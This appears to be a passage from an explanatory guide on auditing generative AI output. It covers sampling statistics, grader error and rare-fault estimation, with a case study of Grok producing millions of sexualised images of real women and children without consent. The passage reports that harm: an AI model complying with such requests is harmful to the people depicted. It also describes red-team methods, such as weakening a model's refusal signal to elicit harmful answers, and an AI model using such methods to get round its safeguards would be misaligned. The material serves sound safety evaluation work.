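A second reviewer helps less when both tend to miss the same faults, as they often do. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults and their errors are independent, only 9% will get past both. But suppose that a fifth of the faults are of a kind neither recognises, such as an insult in a language they don't speak, and that each independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, but about 21% get past both. A second reviewer with a different background may therefore help more than one who is more observant but has the same gaps in knowledge.

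Becker and colleagues report that one study found double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another found it did not. They also warn that its cost may be prohibitive. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases in breast screening detected no more cancers than having two people read each scan. Double reading at the shop would take 48 reviewers, or eight who cover a sixth of the output.

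#### Graded review by risk

A team that can't review every design can choose which ones a person should review. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes this for code that AI agents write for banks and other regulated firms. For the most sensitive tasks, such as a change to the rules for approving loans, a person approves the plan before the agent writes anything and approves the result before it goes live. For other tasks that affect customers, a person approves only the result. Internal tools go live automatically, with monitoring. When a task's risk is unclear, the system applies the strictest treatment.

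Kang estimates that this would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of working with agents, but that range comes from a model with assumed inputs, not from a company that tried it. The scheme fails if the system assigns the wrong risk label with high confidence. For example, a program that grades posters one setting at a time may well put the "Finish Them" poster with the schoolchildren in the pile that nobody reviews. The shop in the table has about ten hours left over, which it could use to review about 1,760 designs from that pile.

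Grading does help reviewers stay attentive, because a larger share of what they read contains faults. *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus* describes a system for detecting harmful content about suicide in which moderators see only what a model has classified as illegal, harmful or potentially harmful. Most online text has nothing to do with suicide, and reading all of it would tire them.

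A shop also needs a rule for when a type of design may move to a less strict grade. Kang asks for at least 20 clean deployments in a row, no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from a compliance team. Twenty is not many, because if one deployment in 20 were faulty, a run of 20 clean ones would still occur 36% of the time. A low rejection rate could also mean that reviewers had stopped reading. Kang also proposes tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change something, which should help to detect this.

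#### Limits on the flow

The shop owns its generator, so it can cut its output to 10,080 designs a day. It gives up whatever the other 20,160 might have earned, which may not be much if most of them would never have sold. A marketplace such as Amazon doesn't have this option, because anyone can submit designs to it.

Naito addresses institutions that accept submissions from anyone, where mistakes are serious, no mechanical check can settle what is correct, and a person or organisation must answer for errors. The proposal limits what enters review without judging its quality. A program counts features that take up reviewers' time, such as the claims, pages and references in a patent application, and divides each count by the median for past applications. It ignores results below one and multiplies the rest, using weights that the institution can adjust. With equal weights, an application at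 twice the median on three features scores 8. Simple applications from people within their allowance go straight into the queue. If an application exceeds the allowance or scores unusually high, a verified person has to wait before it can join the queue. The proposal uses a wait instead of a fee because rich applicants could easily pay a fee.

The institution also caps the hours its reviewers work and carries unfinished items over to the next day. This protects the time for each item but doesn't limit the queue. If a marketplace could review 10,080 designs a day but admitted 30,240, the backlog would grow by 20,160 a day. To stop this, the waiting times and allowances would have to be strict enough to cut admissions by two thirds. An allowance of 100 designs a day would have spread Fowler's 11,200 slogans over 112 days, but a reviewer would still have had to recognise "Hit Her", which would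 get the lowest possible score because it is so short.

Naito acknowledges that under the scheme honest applicants wait longer, the institution has to verify identities, and people adapt to whatever it counts. After the European Patent Office introduced new fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. In Naito's simulation, the scheme delays when load exceeds capacity by a median of three years, compared with only strengthening the review team. The simulation uses assumed ranges, and the advantage disappears in most runs if the scheme's effect on load fades within about six years.

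## Estimating how common a fault is

A shop that reads only some of its designs can still estimate how common faults are in all of them, if it picks the ones to read at random. The owner can use the estimate to judge whether the unread designs probably include ten faults or ten thousand, and whether a recent change to the filter made any difference.

### Why a few thousand outputs can describe millions

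Suppose again that 2% of a shop's posters are faulty, and a reviewer draws 2,000 at random. The sample should contain about 40 faulty posters. In 19 out of 20 such samples, about 28 to 52 will be faulty, giving an estimated fault rate of 1.4% to 2.6%.

The total number of posters hardly affects the margin of error unless the sample is a large share of that total, because the reviewer then has fewer unread posters to estimate. With a sample of 2,000, the margin is 0.59 percentage points if the shop has made 30,240 posters and 0.61 points if it has made 4.6 million.

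The usual 95% confidence interval for a share *p* in a sample of *n* outputs is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If the shop drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much reading.

### Drawing the sample

A random sample must be drawn from a list or a stream. Fowler could have numbered his files and had a program pick 2,000 at random. A service that makes pictures on request has no finished list, but it can give each new picture a 1-in-230 chance of going into the sample. Taking the first 2,000 pictures on Monday morning is easier, but that sample mainly represents pictures made on Monday mornings.

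Outsiders can sample only what a platform lets them collect. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh complains that X, Elon Musk's social network, blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into sexual images made without consent.

Outputs need not all have the same chance of being selected for review, as long as the operator knows the chances. In the earlier example of a million pictures, a rule flagged 10,940 and passed 989,060. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 from each group and finds 87 faults among the flagged pictures and none among the others. Simply pooling the samples gives 87 faults in 2,000 pictures, or 4.4%, which is more than 40 times the true rate. But each flagged picture in the sample represents about 11 pictures, so the 87 faults represent about 950, and the estimate is close to the true 0.1%. Each sampled picture from the other group represents 989, so one fault there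 would have roughly doubled the estimate.

Reviewers also need a written definition of the fault before they start. Without one, they settle doubtful cases as they go, and two people can report different rates from the same pictures. The definition must specify whether the rate is per output or per view. A sample of outputs counts a picture nobody opened the same as one a million people saw, so it measures how often the generator produces the fault, not how often the public sees it.

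### When a sample contains no faults

The formula for the interval fails when the sample contains no faults, because it then gives 0% plus or minus 0%. The operator can instead calculate an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate of faults is *p*, the chance that all *n* outputs in a sample are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. An operator who finds no faults in *n* outputs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

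| Outputs read | Margin around a share of 50% | Highest rate if none is faulty | Faults this allows in 4.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 9.8 points | 3% | 138,000 |
| 1,000 | ± 3.1 points | 0.3% | 13,800 |
| 3,000 | ± 1.8 points | 0.1% | 4,600 |
| 20,000 | ± 0.7 points | 0.015% | 690 |

Reading 3,000 clean outputs at five seconds each takes an operator more than four hours, and 4.6 million outputs could still contain about 4,600 faults. They could also contain none, since the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the fault rate. To lower that limit to one in a million, the operator would have to read three million clean outputs, so faults that rare call for a search instead of a random sample.

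The rule also assumes that the reader recognises every fault. A reader who misses 30% of them, as people did in the Wolfe group's experiment when targets were rarest, can claim only that the true number is below about 6,600.

### Three audits of Grok's pictures

Musk's company xAI owns X and makes the chatbot Grok, which has a public account on X. Users could ask the account to alter a photograph in someone's post, and Grok would publish the result as a reply. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that on 29 December 2025 Musk announced a way to edit any image on X with a single click. Two days later he shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in real photographs.

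*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), puts Grok's output at more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users. The following week it said that nobody could use the Grok account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

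Three organisations tried to measure how many of the pictures were sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million. In that sample, 12,995 images were sexualised and 101 of these appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Each sampled image represented about 231 on X, so the Center multiplied both counts by that number and estimated that there were 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

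Conger and colleagues used one model to find images of women among 525,000 images and another to classify whether those images were sexual. The models were probably Grounding DINO, which locates objects in pictures, and OpenAI's moderation service, since the article links to both. The reporters also checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

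The earliest audit was *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images without filtering for content and used a small Gemini model to record whether each showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether they wore "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. The model classified 53% of the images as showing someone in minimal attire.

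| Audit | Dates of the images | Images graded | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, drawn at random | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000, with no content filter | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |

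### Why 41%, 53% and 65% are compatible

Sampling error cannot explain the gaps between these figures. The Center's 65% has a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points, and a random sample of 525,000 would have a margin of about 0.13 points. If all three audits had measured the same thing in the same pictures, at least two would have to be wrong.

However, Conger and colleagues counted only women, while the Center also counted men and children. Bouchaud included everyone too, but found that 81% of the images with minimal attire showed women. Women in minimal attire therefore made up about 43% of all the images, close to the 41% in the Times.

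The auditors also looked for different things. The Center's definition, which Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reprints, covers photorealistic pictures of a person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as images of sexual fluids. The Center would count a man in swimming trunks, but Conger and colleagues would not. It would also count a fully dressed woman in a sexual pose, unlike Bouchaud, who asked only about clothing. The Center had the widest definition and found the highest share.

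Denominators can cause confusion even within one audit. Bouchaud gives 53% as a share of all images and 55% as a share of the 94% that showed a person. (These two figures don't quite agree, since 55% of 94% is just under 52%, but a difference of one point changes nothing here.)

The periods overlap on only one day, 1 January. Six of Bouchaud's eight days came before the surge, in which Grok went from posting about 35,000 images a day to nearly 490,000. The requests may well have been different before the surge, when fewer people knew about the feature.

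How far each result extends depends on how the group collected its images. The Center could scale up its counts because it had a random sample and an estimate of the total. Conger and colleagues extended a result from seven days to nine, which assumes that the other two days were similar. Bouchaud called the collection "not exhaustive" and made no claims about images outside it. Its 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, an average of more than two each. If the collection picked up whole conversations, with several versions of the same photograph, it contains less information than 20,000 independent draws, and the standard formula would give too narrow an interval.

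All three figures could therefore be correct, but their compatibility doesn't show that they are. None of them measures exactly how common faults are. The Center would have counted a picture of a woman in a swimsuit even if she had asked for it herself and was happy with it. Under a post by one teenager, Bouchaud found other users asking Grok to put her in an SS uniform and to turn her into an obese orc. Grok complied, but a count of pictures in minimal attire could miss both results.

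### The 101 images of children

The sexualised images of children made up 0.5% of the Center's sample. For a small count in a large sample, a rough 95% interval is the count plus or minus twice its square root, which here gives 81 to 121. A more exact calculation gives 82 to 123. Multiplying by 231 gives roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images on X.

This interval covers only sampling error, the chance variation in which 20,000 images the Center drew. Changing the definition could move the estimate further. Red Hot Cyber reports that Grok also made about 9,900 cartoon-style sexualised images of children, which the definition excludes because they are not photorealistic. Including them would raise the estimate to about 33,000, well outside the interval.

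Bouchaud found far fewer such images in a collection of the same size. The Gemini model classified 2% of the 20,000 images, about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. The press reported this percentage widely, but most of those images were not sexual, and the category included 18-year-olds, who are adults. Bouchaud checked the flagged images by hand and found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal clothing.

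If the underlying rate were the same, chance alone would rarely produce 30 images in one sample and 101 in another. The difference in dates could explain some of the gap, as could the Center's wider definition. Bouchaud also manually checked only the images that the model had classified as showing someone young, so the count left out any child misclassified as an adult.

### False alarms from a machine grader

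All three audits used a machine grader to label the images. The share that a grader reports mixes faults it has caught with false alarms:

observed share = true prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − true prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

An auditor who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can solve this for the unknown:

true prevalence = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

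For common faults the correction is often modest. If a grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 95% flags 65% of the images, the true share is 66.7%. For rare faults the correction can change the result completely. Even a grader with a specificity of 99.5% would flag about 100 of 20,000 images if none of them were faulty. The next table applies the correction to 101 flags in 20,000 images, assuming a sensitivity of 95% and no check by a person.

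| Specificity | False alarms in 20,000 clean images | Corrected number in the sample | Corrected number on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 106 | about 24,600 |
| 99.9% | 20 | 85 | about 19,700 |
| 99.7% | 60 | 43 | about 10,000 |
| 99.5% | 100 | 1 | about 250 |

With a specificity of 99.4%, the formula gives a negative number of images. That would mean the assumed specificity was too low or the sample happened to contain unusually few false alarms.

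Telling these rows apart takes a lot of labelled data. By the rule of three, an auditor needs about 3,000 images without the fault, and no false alarms among them, to show that specificity is above 99.9%.

The soundness of the Center's estimate therefore depends on whether people looked at the 101 images, which they probably did. According to Red Hot Cyber, the Center used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as its grader and then verified by hand that every image of a child clearly showed a minor. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* quotes a Center spokesperson as saying the estimate was based on "a manually reviewed, representative sample". The Decoder labels the same counts "AI-assisted analysis", which is compatible with a manual check. These accounts are brief and secondhand, and they don't include the number of flagged images that reviewers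 rejected.

If reviewers did check every flagged image, false alarms are not much of a concern, but 101 is closer to a minimum, because reviewers who look only at flagged images will not find the images of children that the grader missed. If the grader caught 80% of all such images, the sample contained about 126, which would mean about 29,000 on X.

The 65% figure depends more on the grader, because it covers thousands of images. Red Hot Cyber gives the grader's F1 score as 95%. If precision and sensitivity were both 95%, the false alarms and misses would cancel out, and 65% would be right. A grader could also get that score by catching every sexualised image but being wrong in nearly 10% of its flags, in which case the true share would be about 59%. If it raised no false alarms but missed nearly 10% of the sexualised images, the true share would be about 72%. If the score applies to this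 category and to a similar mix of images, the true number on X could be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.3 million. Sampling error alone gives a much narrower range of 2.97 to 3.03 million.

Checking more images with the same grader would not narrow the wider range. The 41% figure in the Times was based on 525,000 images and had hardly any sampling error, so its accuracy depends almost entirely on the two models and on how similar the unexamined days were to the examined ones.

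### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

At five seconds per image, one person could look at the Center's 20,000 images in about 28 hours, though the work would be distressing and could expose them to illegal material. Looking at 525,000 would take more than 700 hours. An auditor with that many images can use prediction-powered inference, in which a machine labels all of them, people label a small random subset, and the auditor uses the human labels to correct the machine's total.

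Suppose an automated grader labels 500,000 pictures and flags 41% as faulty. People then label 1,000 of the same pictures, chosen at random, without seeing the grader's labels. They disagree with the grader on 100. In 70 of these cases the grader missed a fault, and in the other 30 it raised a false alarm. The grader's total for the 1,000 pictures is too low by 40, or four percentage points. Adding this to the 41% gives a corrected estimate of 45%.

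The margin of error is about 1.9 points, and nearly all of it comes from the 1,000 human labels. Without the grader, those labels would have given a margin of 3.1 points. People would have had to label about 2,500 pictures to reach 1.9 points by hand, so the grader saved them from labeling 1,500. The grader helps less the more often it disagrees with people, and in this example it would stop helping if they disagreed on about a quarter of the pictures.

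The correction works even with a poor grader, and nobody has to assume a value for the grader's sensitivity or specificity. But the human labels must be right, and the subset must be drawn at random from the same pictures. Checking only the pictures the grader flagged would have revealed the 30 false alarms but none of the 70 misses.

Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and reports that this confirmed the percentages. If the human labels matched the model's on all 100, the rule of three would put the rate of disagreement below 3%. If only the percentages matched, the check is much weaker, because a share of around 55% in a sample of 100 images has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points.

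Checking a small random subset also works poorly for rare faults. Among 1,000 images from the Center's sample, only about five would be sexualised images of children. It makes more sense to check every flagged image and a random sample of the unflagged ones. If people checked 3,000 unflagged images and found no sexualised images of children, the estimate of 23,000 such images on X would be too low by at most about 4,600.

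### A grader that reverses a ranking

A grader's errors may cancel out for one generator but not for another, which matters when an operator compares the two. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, tested graders on counting the objects or parts in a picture, a simpler task than judging whether the picture is sexual. They asked image generators for pictures of, for example, three chairs or a dresser with six drawers. Members of the team labelled 6,240 pictures by hand, passing a picture if a person could count the objects clearly and the number was right.

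One grader, an object detector trained on examples, produced an overall pass rate within five percentage points of the human graders' rate, but only because its errors largely cancelled out. It passed far too many pictures of traffic lights and too few of phones and chairs. On individual pictures, it agreed with the human graders hardly more often than expected by chance.

People gave Qwen-Image a pass rate 25 points higher than FLUX.2-dev's. Li and colleagues tried 20 combinations of grading model and instructions, and all of them produced a smaller gap than the human ratings did, by 7.5 to 25 points. They then added a third generator, Z-Image, and used one grading model with four sets of instructions. The human pass rates were 92.0% for Qwen-Image, 71.3% for Z-Image and 66.6% for FLUX.2-dev, but the grading model ranked FLUX.2-dev above Z-Image with all four sets of instructions, by 3.1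 to 6.4 points.

The grader was quite accurate on Z-Image, with an error of at most 2.6 points, but gave FLUX.2-dev between 5 and 11 points too many. Much of this overestimate came from pictures of traffic lights. FLUX.2-dev often put several signal heads on one pole, and people rejected most of these pictures because there was no clear way to count the lights. Graders often counted them anyway and arrived at the number in the prompt.

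The reversal holds for this set of prompts, but Li and colleagues warn that even the human ranking of Z-Image and FLUX.2-dev is uncertain for a wider range of prompts. Only one person labelled the Z-Image pictures. More capable graders also did poorly. GPT-5.5 counted the clover leaflets correctly in only 60% of the pictures that people could count.

A grader's error rates, like a filter's, therefore don't carry over from one generator to another. They can also change for a single generator if an update or a new filter alters the kind of pictures it makes. Having people label a small set of new pictures after each change would show whether the old correction still applies.

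### What the audits could not see

All three audits of Grok covered pictures the chatbot had posted publicly on X. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) notes this limit in its summary of the Center's report. People could also make pictures in Grok's app and on its website, where outsiders had no public feed to sample.

Evidence about this private use comes from material that reached the public in other ways. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that its analysts found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok, after users of a dark web forum boasted of making such images with it. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes 2,000 conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity and were far more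 explicit than the pictures on X. These cases show that the app and website produced such material, but they can't be used to estimate how common it was, because nobody sampled them at random from everything users made there.

Deleted images can also distort an audit. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the Center's 101 sexualised images of children were still on X on 15 January. An auditor who started collecting that day would have missed most of them. Bouchaud collected images on 2 January, so the sample probably lacks anything that X or its users had removed by then.

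The audits also did not measure consent. Engadget notes that the Center did not look at the prompts, so its estimate does not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures that users made from text alone. This distinction determines which pictures broke the rule X announced in January, which applied to real people.

Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, which give some indirect evidence about consent. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. But only a quarter or somewhat more of the mentions were requests for images, and a post's author may not be the person in its photograph. To measure consent, an auditor would need a sample of pictures with their prompts and original photographs, and might still have to ask the people in them.

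### After the restrictions

AI Forensics reported that the share of Grok's pictures on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. This drop is much too large to come from sampling error, and probably too large to come from a change in the grader's accuracy.

The cause of this drop is less clear. AI Forensics takes it as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards. But the feature's users had also changed. Verified users made 22% of the images before X restricted the feature to subscribers, and virtually all of them afterwards. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* also suggests that even basic safeguards can reduce abuse, but it found in data from 7 January that a few prolific accounts produced a substantial part of that abuse. Losing some of those accounts could have lowered the share even without a new filter. The total number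 of images fell too, so the number of pictures in minimal attire must have fallen proportionally more than their share did.

The choice of definition also affects the estimate after a restriction. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A one-piece suit counts as swimwear under the Center's definition, but a grader looking for "minimal attire" might not count it. If users change their requests to get around a new rule, an audit that uses the rule's wording will overstate the improvement.

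Grok's app and website continued to produce sexual pictures after X restricted the public account. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED later reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos made without consent.

The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation in October.

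## Looking for rare faults before release

The audits of Grok counted pictures that were already public. Before release, an operator has only test outputs, and a test can easily be too small to contain a rare fault. Suppose one output in a million is faulty. A test of 10,000 outputs has about a 1% chance of containing a faulty one, but the generator will produce about 100 faulty outputs in its first 100 million. If the test finds no faults, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the fault rate at about 3 in 10,000, which would allow as many as 30,000 faulty outputs in the same 100 million.

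A fault may appear in one output in a million because one request in a million asks for something that the generator always gets wrong. The operator then has to find such a request, and a single picture will expose the fault. Or the fault may depend on the random seed, so that every request carries the same tiny risk. In that case, the operator has to make millions of pictures or estimate the rate indirectly.

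### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

An ordinary test runs each request once and records a pass or a fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each request by measuring its elicitation probability, the share of its outputs that would show the unwanted behaviour. A request that fails three times in 100 runs and one that fails once in 10,000 would probably both pass a single-run test.

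Researchers can calculate how likely a language model is to produce one particular text without running it repeatedly, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. This works even for a text the model would produce only once in a million runs.

The forecast uses only the highest of these probabilities. In a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest gives a rough idea of the worst request in any 1,000, and the tenth riskiest a rough idea of the worst in any 100. A larger release will include even riskier requests. To project how much riskier, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. If *Q*(*n*) is the score that only one request in *n* exceeds, the fitted relation is:

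ln(1 ÷ *n*) = *a* × *Q*(*n*) + *b*

They find *a* and *b* by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of *n*. The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. It implies that the logarithm of the worst request's probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

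Suppose the ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 requests lie exactly on such a line, and that the tenth-riskiest request fails once in a million runs (10⁻⁶) and the riskiest once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should fall by a third again at each further tenfold step.

| Number of requests | Exponent | How often the worst request fails |
|---|---|---|
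| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, tried this on four of the company's language models. They chose 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals and biological agents and had another model write 100,000 requests on each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be, then compared the forecast with the measured value.

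The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which assumed that all the scores followed a normal distribution, was off by a factor of about 250. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, as were 86% of those from 900 requests to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Errors were in the dangerous direction, too low, for 34% of the forecasts and for 72% of those made with the simpler method.

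An operator may care more about whether any bad output will occur than about the worst request. The chance of at least one bad output can be high even when no single request is especially risky. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues used a test of 1,000 requests to forecast this chance for up to 500,000 requests, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20.

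Those results concern one fixed text per topic, although a model could express the same dangerous information in many ways. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers ran 10,000 requests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, 100 to 500 times each, and counted any answer containing a key term as a failure. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average. But with so few runs per request, the researchers could not measure probabilities much below 1 in 500, so these forecasts had far less room for error than those for the fixed texts. They also left out any topic on which one of the first 100 requests failed at least half the time, because a developer would not need a forecast there. When no test request failed more than half the time but a later one did, the method predicted this in 75% of cases.

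The line depends on ten points, so a small change in the test can shift it considerably. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because checking a forecast for a billion requests would be too expensive. They think the method would extend that far, but their evidence covers far fewer requests.

The method would be expensive for an image shop. Running 1,000 prompts 100 times each produces 100,000 pictures, and a prompt that fails once in 10,000 runs will probably show no failures in its 100. If fewer than ten prompts fail at all, the shop has too few points to fit the line. When this happened in the Haiku experiment, Jones and colleagues increased the number of runs to 500.

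### Making the fault common on purpose

An operator who can change how often a generator makes certain designs doesn't have to wait for the rare ones. In importance sampling, the operator draws outputs from an altered generator in which the fault is common. To correct for the change, the operator weights each output by its probability under the ordinary generator divided by its probability under the altered one.

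Suppose a shop's poster generator chooses pictures and logos independently. A picture of schoolchildren appears on one poster in 1,000 and a brewery's logo on one in 1,000, so they appear together on one poster in a million. The owner sets up a test version in which each appears half the time, and generates 1,000 posters with it.

| Poster shows | Ordinary share | Share in test version | Weight | Expected number in the test |
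|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children and brewery | 0.0001% | 25% | 0.000004 | 250 |
| Children only | 0.0999% | 25% | 0.003996 | 250 |
| Brewery only | 0.0999% | 25% | 0.003996 | 250 |
| Neither | 99.8001% | 25% | 3.992 | 250 |

The owner reads all 1,000 posters and rejects 200 of the 250 that show both. The other 50 announce a donation to a school. The estimated fault rate is 200 × 0.000004 ÷ 1,000, or 0.8 in a million, which means about 80 faulty posters in 100 million, with a margin of error of about ten either way. To get an equally precise estimate from the ordinary generator, the owner would have to read more than 300 million posters.

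The saving depends on altering the right thing. Suppose one of the 250 posters that show neither the children nor the brewery is also faulty. That poster alone adds 3.992 ÷ 1,000, or 0.4 percentage points, to the estimate, making it about 5,000 times as large. The new estimate may be closer to the truth, but it depends almost entirely on one poster. If the test version cannot make a certain kind of poster, the estimate leaves out faults in that kind, however many posters the owner reads.

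### Importance sampling in language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) ran an early test of the idea on language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random strings of words and symbols to three very small models and estimated how often a given word would be the model's top prediction for the next word. They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings to find the true probabilities, then picked words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, too few for plain random sampling to produce most of these words even once.

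Importance sampling did best. One version made helpful words more likely at each position separately, and another accounted for how the words combined. The second did better on the larger models, probably because words interact more in them. Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probabilities from patterns in the models' internal calculations, without finding any input that produced the word. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. They remain interested in it because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an example of the fault.

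Wu and Hilton studied single words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer of any length to a particular request. They make an unsafe copy of the model by weakening the internal signal associated with refusing. They then draw answers from the copy, have a machine grader mark the harmful ones, and weight each of these by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the copy. If the copy gives an answer once in 10 runs and the original gives it once in 100,000, that answer's weight is 1 in 10,000.

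A very unsafe copy produces many harmful answers, but they may be unlike anything the original would write, and the weights then become erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the copy with the original, or let the original take over after the first few words. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the blend that should give the steadiest estimates.

They tested five models on 313 harmful requests. For comparison, they drew 10,000 answers per request from each original model, more than three million answers per model. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, it could measure rates of about one harmful answer in 10,000, although 95% of ordinary samples of that size would contain none.

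The comparison is imprecise for rare answers. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which none of the 10,000 answers was harmful. The match between their estimates and the larger sample is therefore little evidence of accuracy for much rarer answers, and some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion.

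Two models that looked equally safe when tested with one answer per request differed when Angell and colleagues sampled many. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

Making an unsafe copy requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside auditors seldom have. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do without the copy and sample only from the original model. Their program pauses while answers are still incomplete and generates more continuations from the beginnings that seem most likely to lead to the rare event. It weights the answers so that this extra sampling doesn't bias the estimate. If it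 continues one promising beginning four times, for example, each continuation can count as a quarter. The researchers report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on both small and large models.

### Searching combinations of objects and attributes

The largest search of this kind for image models is FailureAtlas, a program that Chen, Zhang and colleagues built to find prompts that a model can't draw properly (*Failure Atlas*, 2025). It works from a list of 758 objects and 437 attributes, such as colours, materials and actions. Like combinatorial testing, it needs such a list because nobody can enumerate every possible free-text prompt.

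The search starts with prompts for a single object, such as a screwdriver. The image model makes 25 pictures for each prompt, and a machine grader answers multiple-choice questions about them. If fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt, Chen and colleagues count the prompt as a failing group, or "error slice". When a prompt passes, the program adds one attribute and tests again, then adds a second. When a prompt fails, the program skips all the longer prompts built on it. Skipping them saves a great deal of work, but it assumes that more detail makes a picture harder to draw, which is occasionally false. For example, a model might draw "a red strawberry" more reliably than "a strawberry".

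| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5: failed / tested | SDXL Turbo: failed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 162 / 758 (21%) | 91 / 758 (12%) |
| Object and one attribute | 113,418 / 134,816 (84%) | 108,111 / 150,170 (72%) |
| Object and two attributes | 133,850 / 303,893 (44%) | 331,740 / 889,487 (37%) |
| Total | 247,430 / 439,467 (56%) | 439,942 / 1,040,415 (42%) |

SDXL Turbo has far more failing groups even though it is the better model. It passed more of the short prompts, so the program went on to test more than twice as many prompts in total. The number of failing groups is therefore a poor way to compare models.

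Both models are now old, and Chen and colleagues report only selected examples from two newer ones, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux.1-dev. Stable Diffusion 3.5 often drew a red tomato when the prompt asked for a pink one, although it could draw a purple one. Flux.1-dev had trouble drawing bent keys and often failed to make a camera grey, though other colours worked. These examples show that unusual combinations still caused failures in the newer models, but not how many combinations did.

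The failures are rare only because few people ask for a bent key. They are common within a failing group, since a group counts as failing only if at least a fifth of the grader's answers are wrong. The search would miss a prompt that gives an offensive picture once in 10,000 tries.

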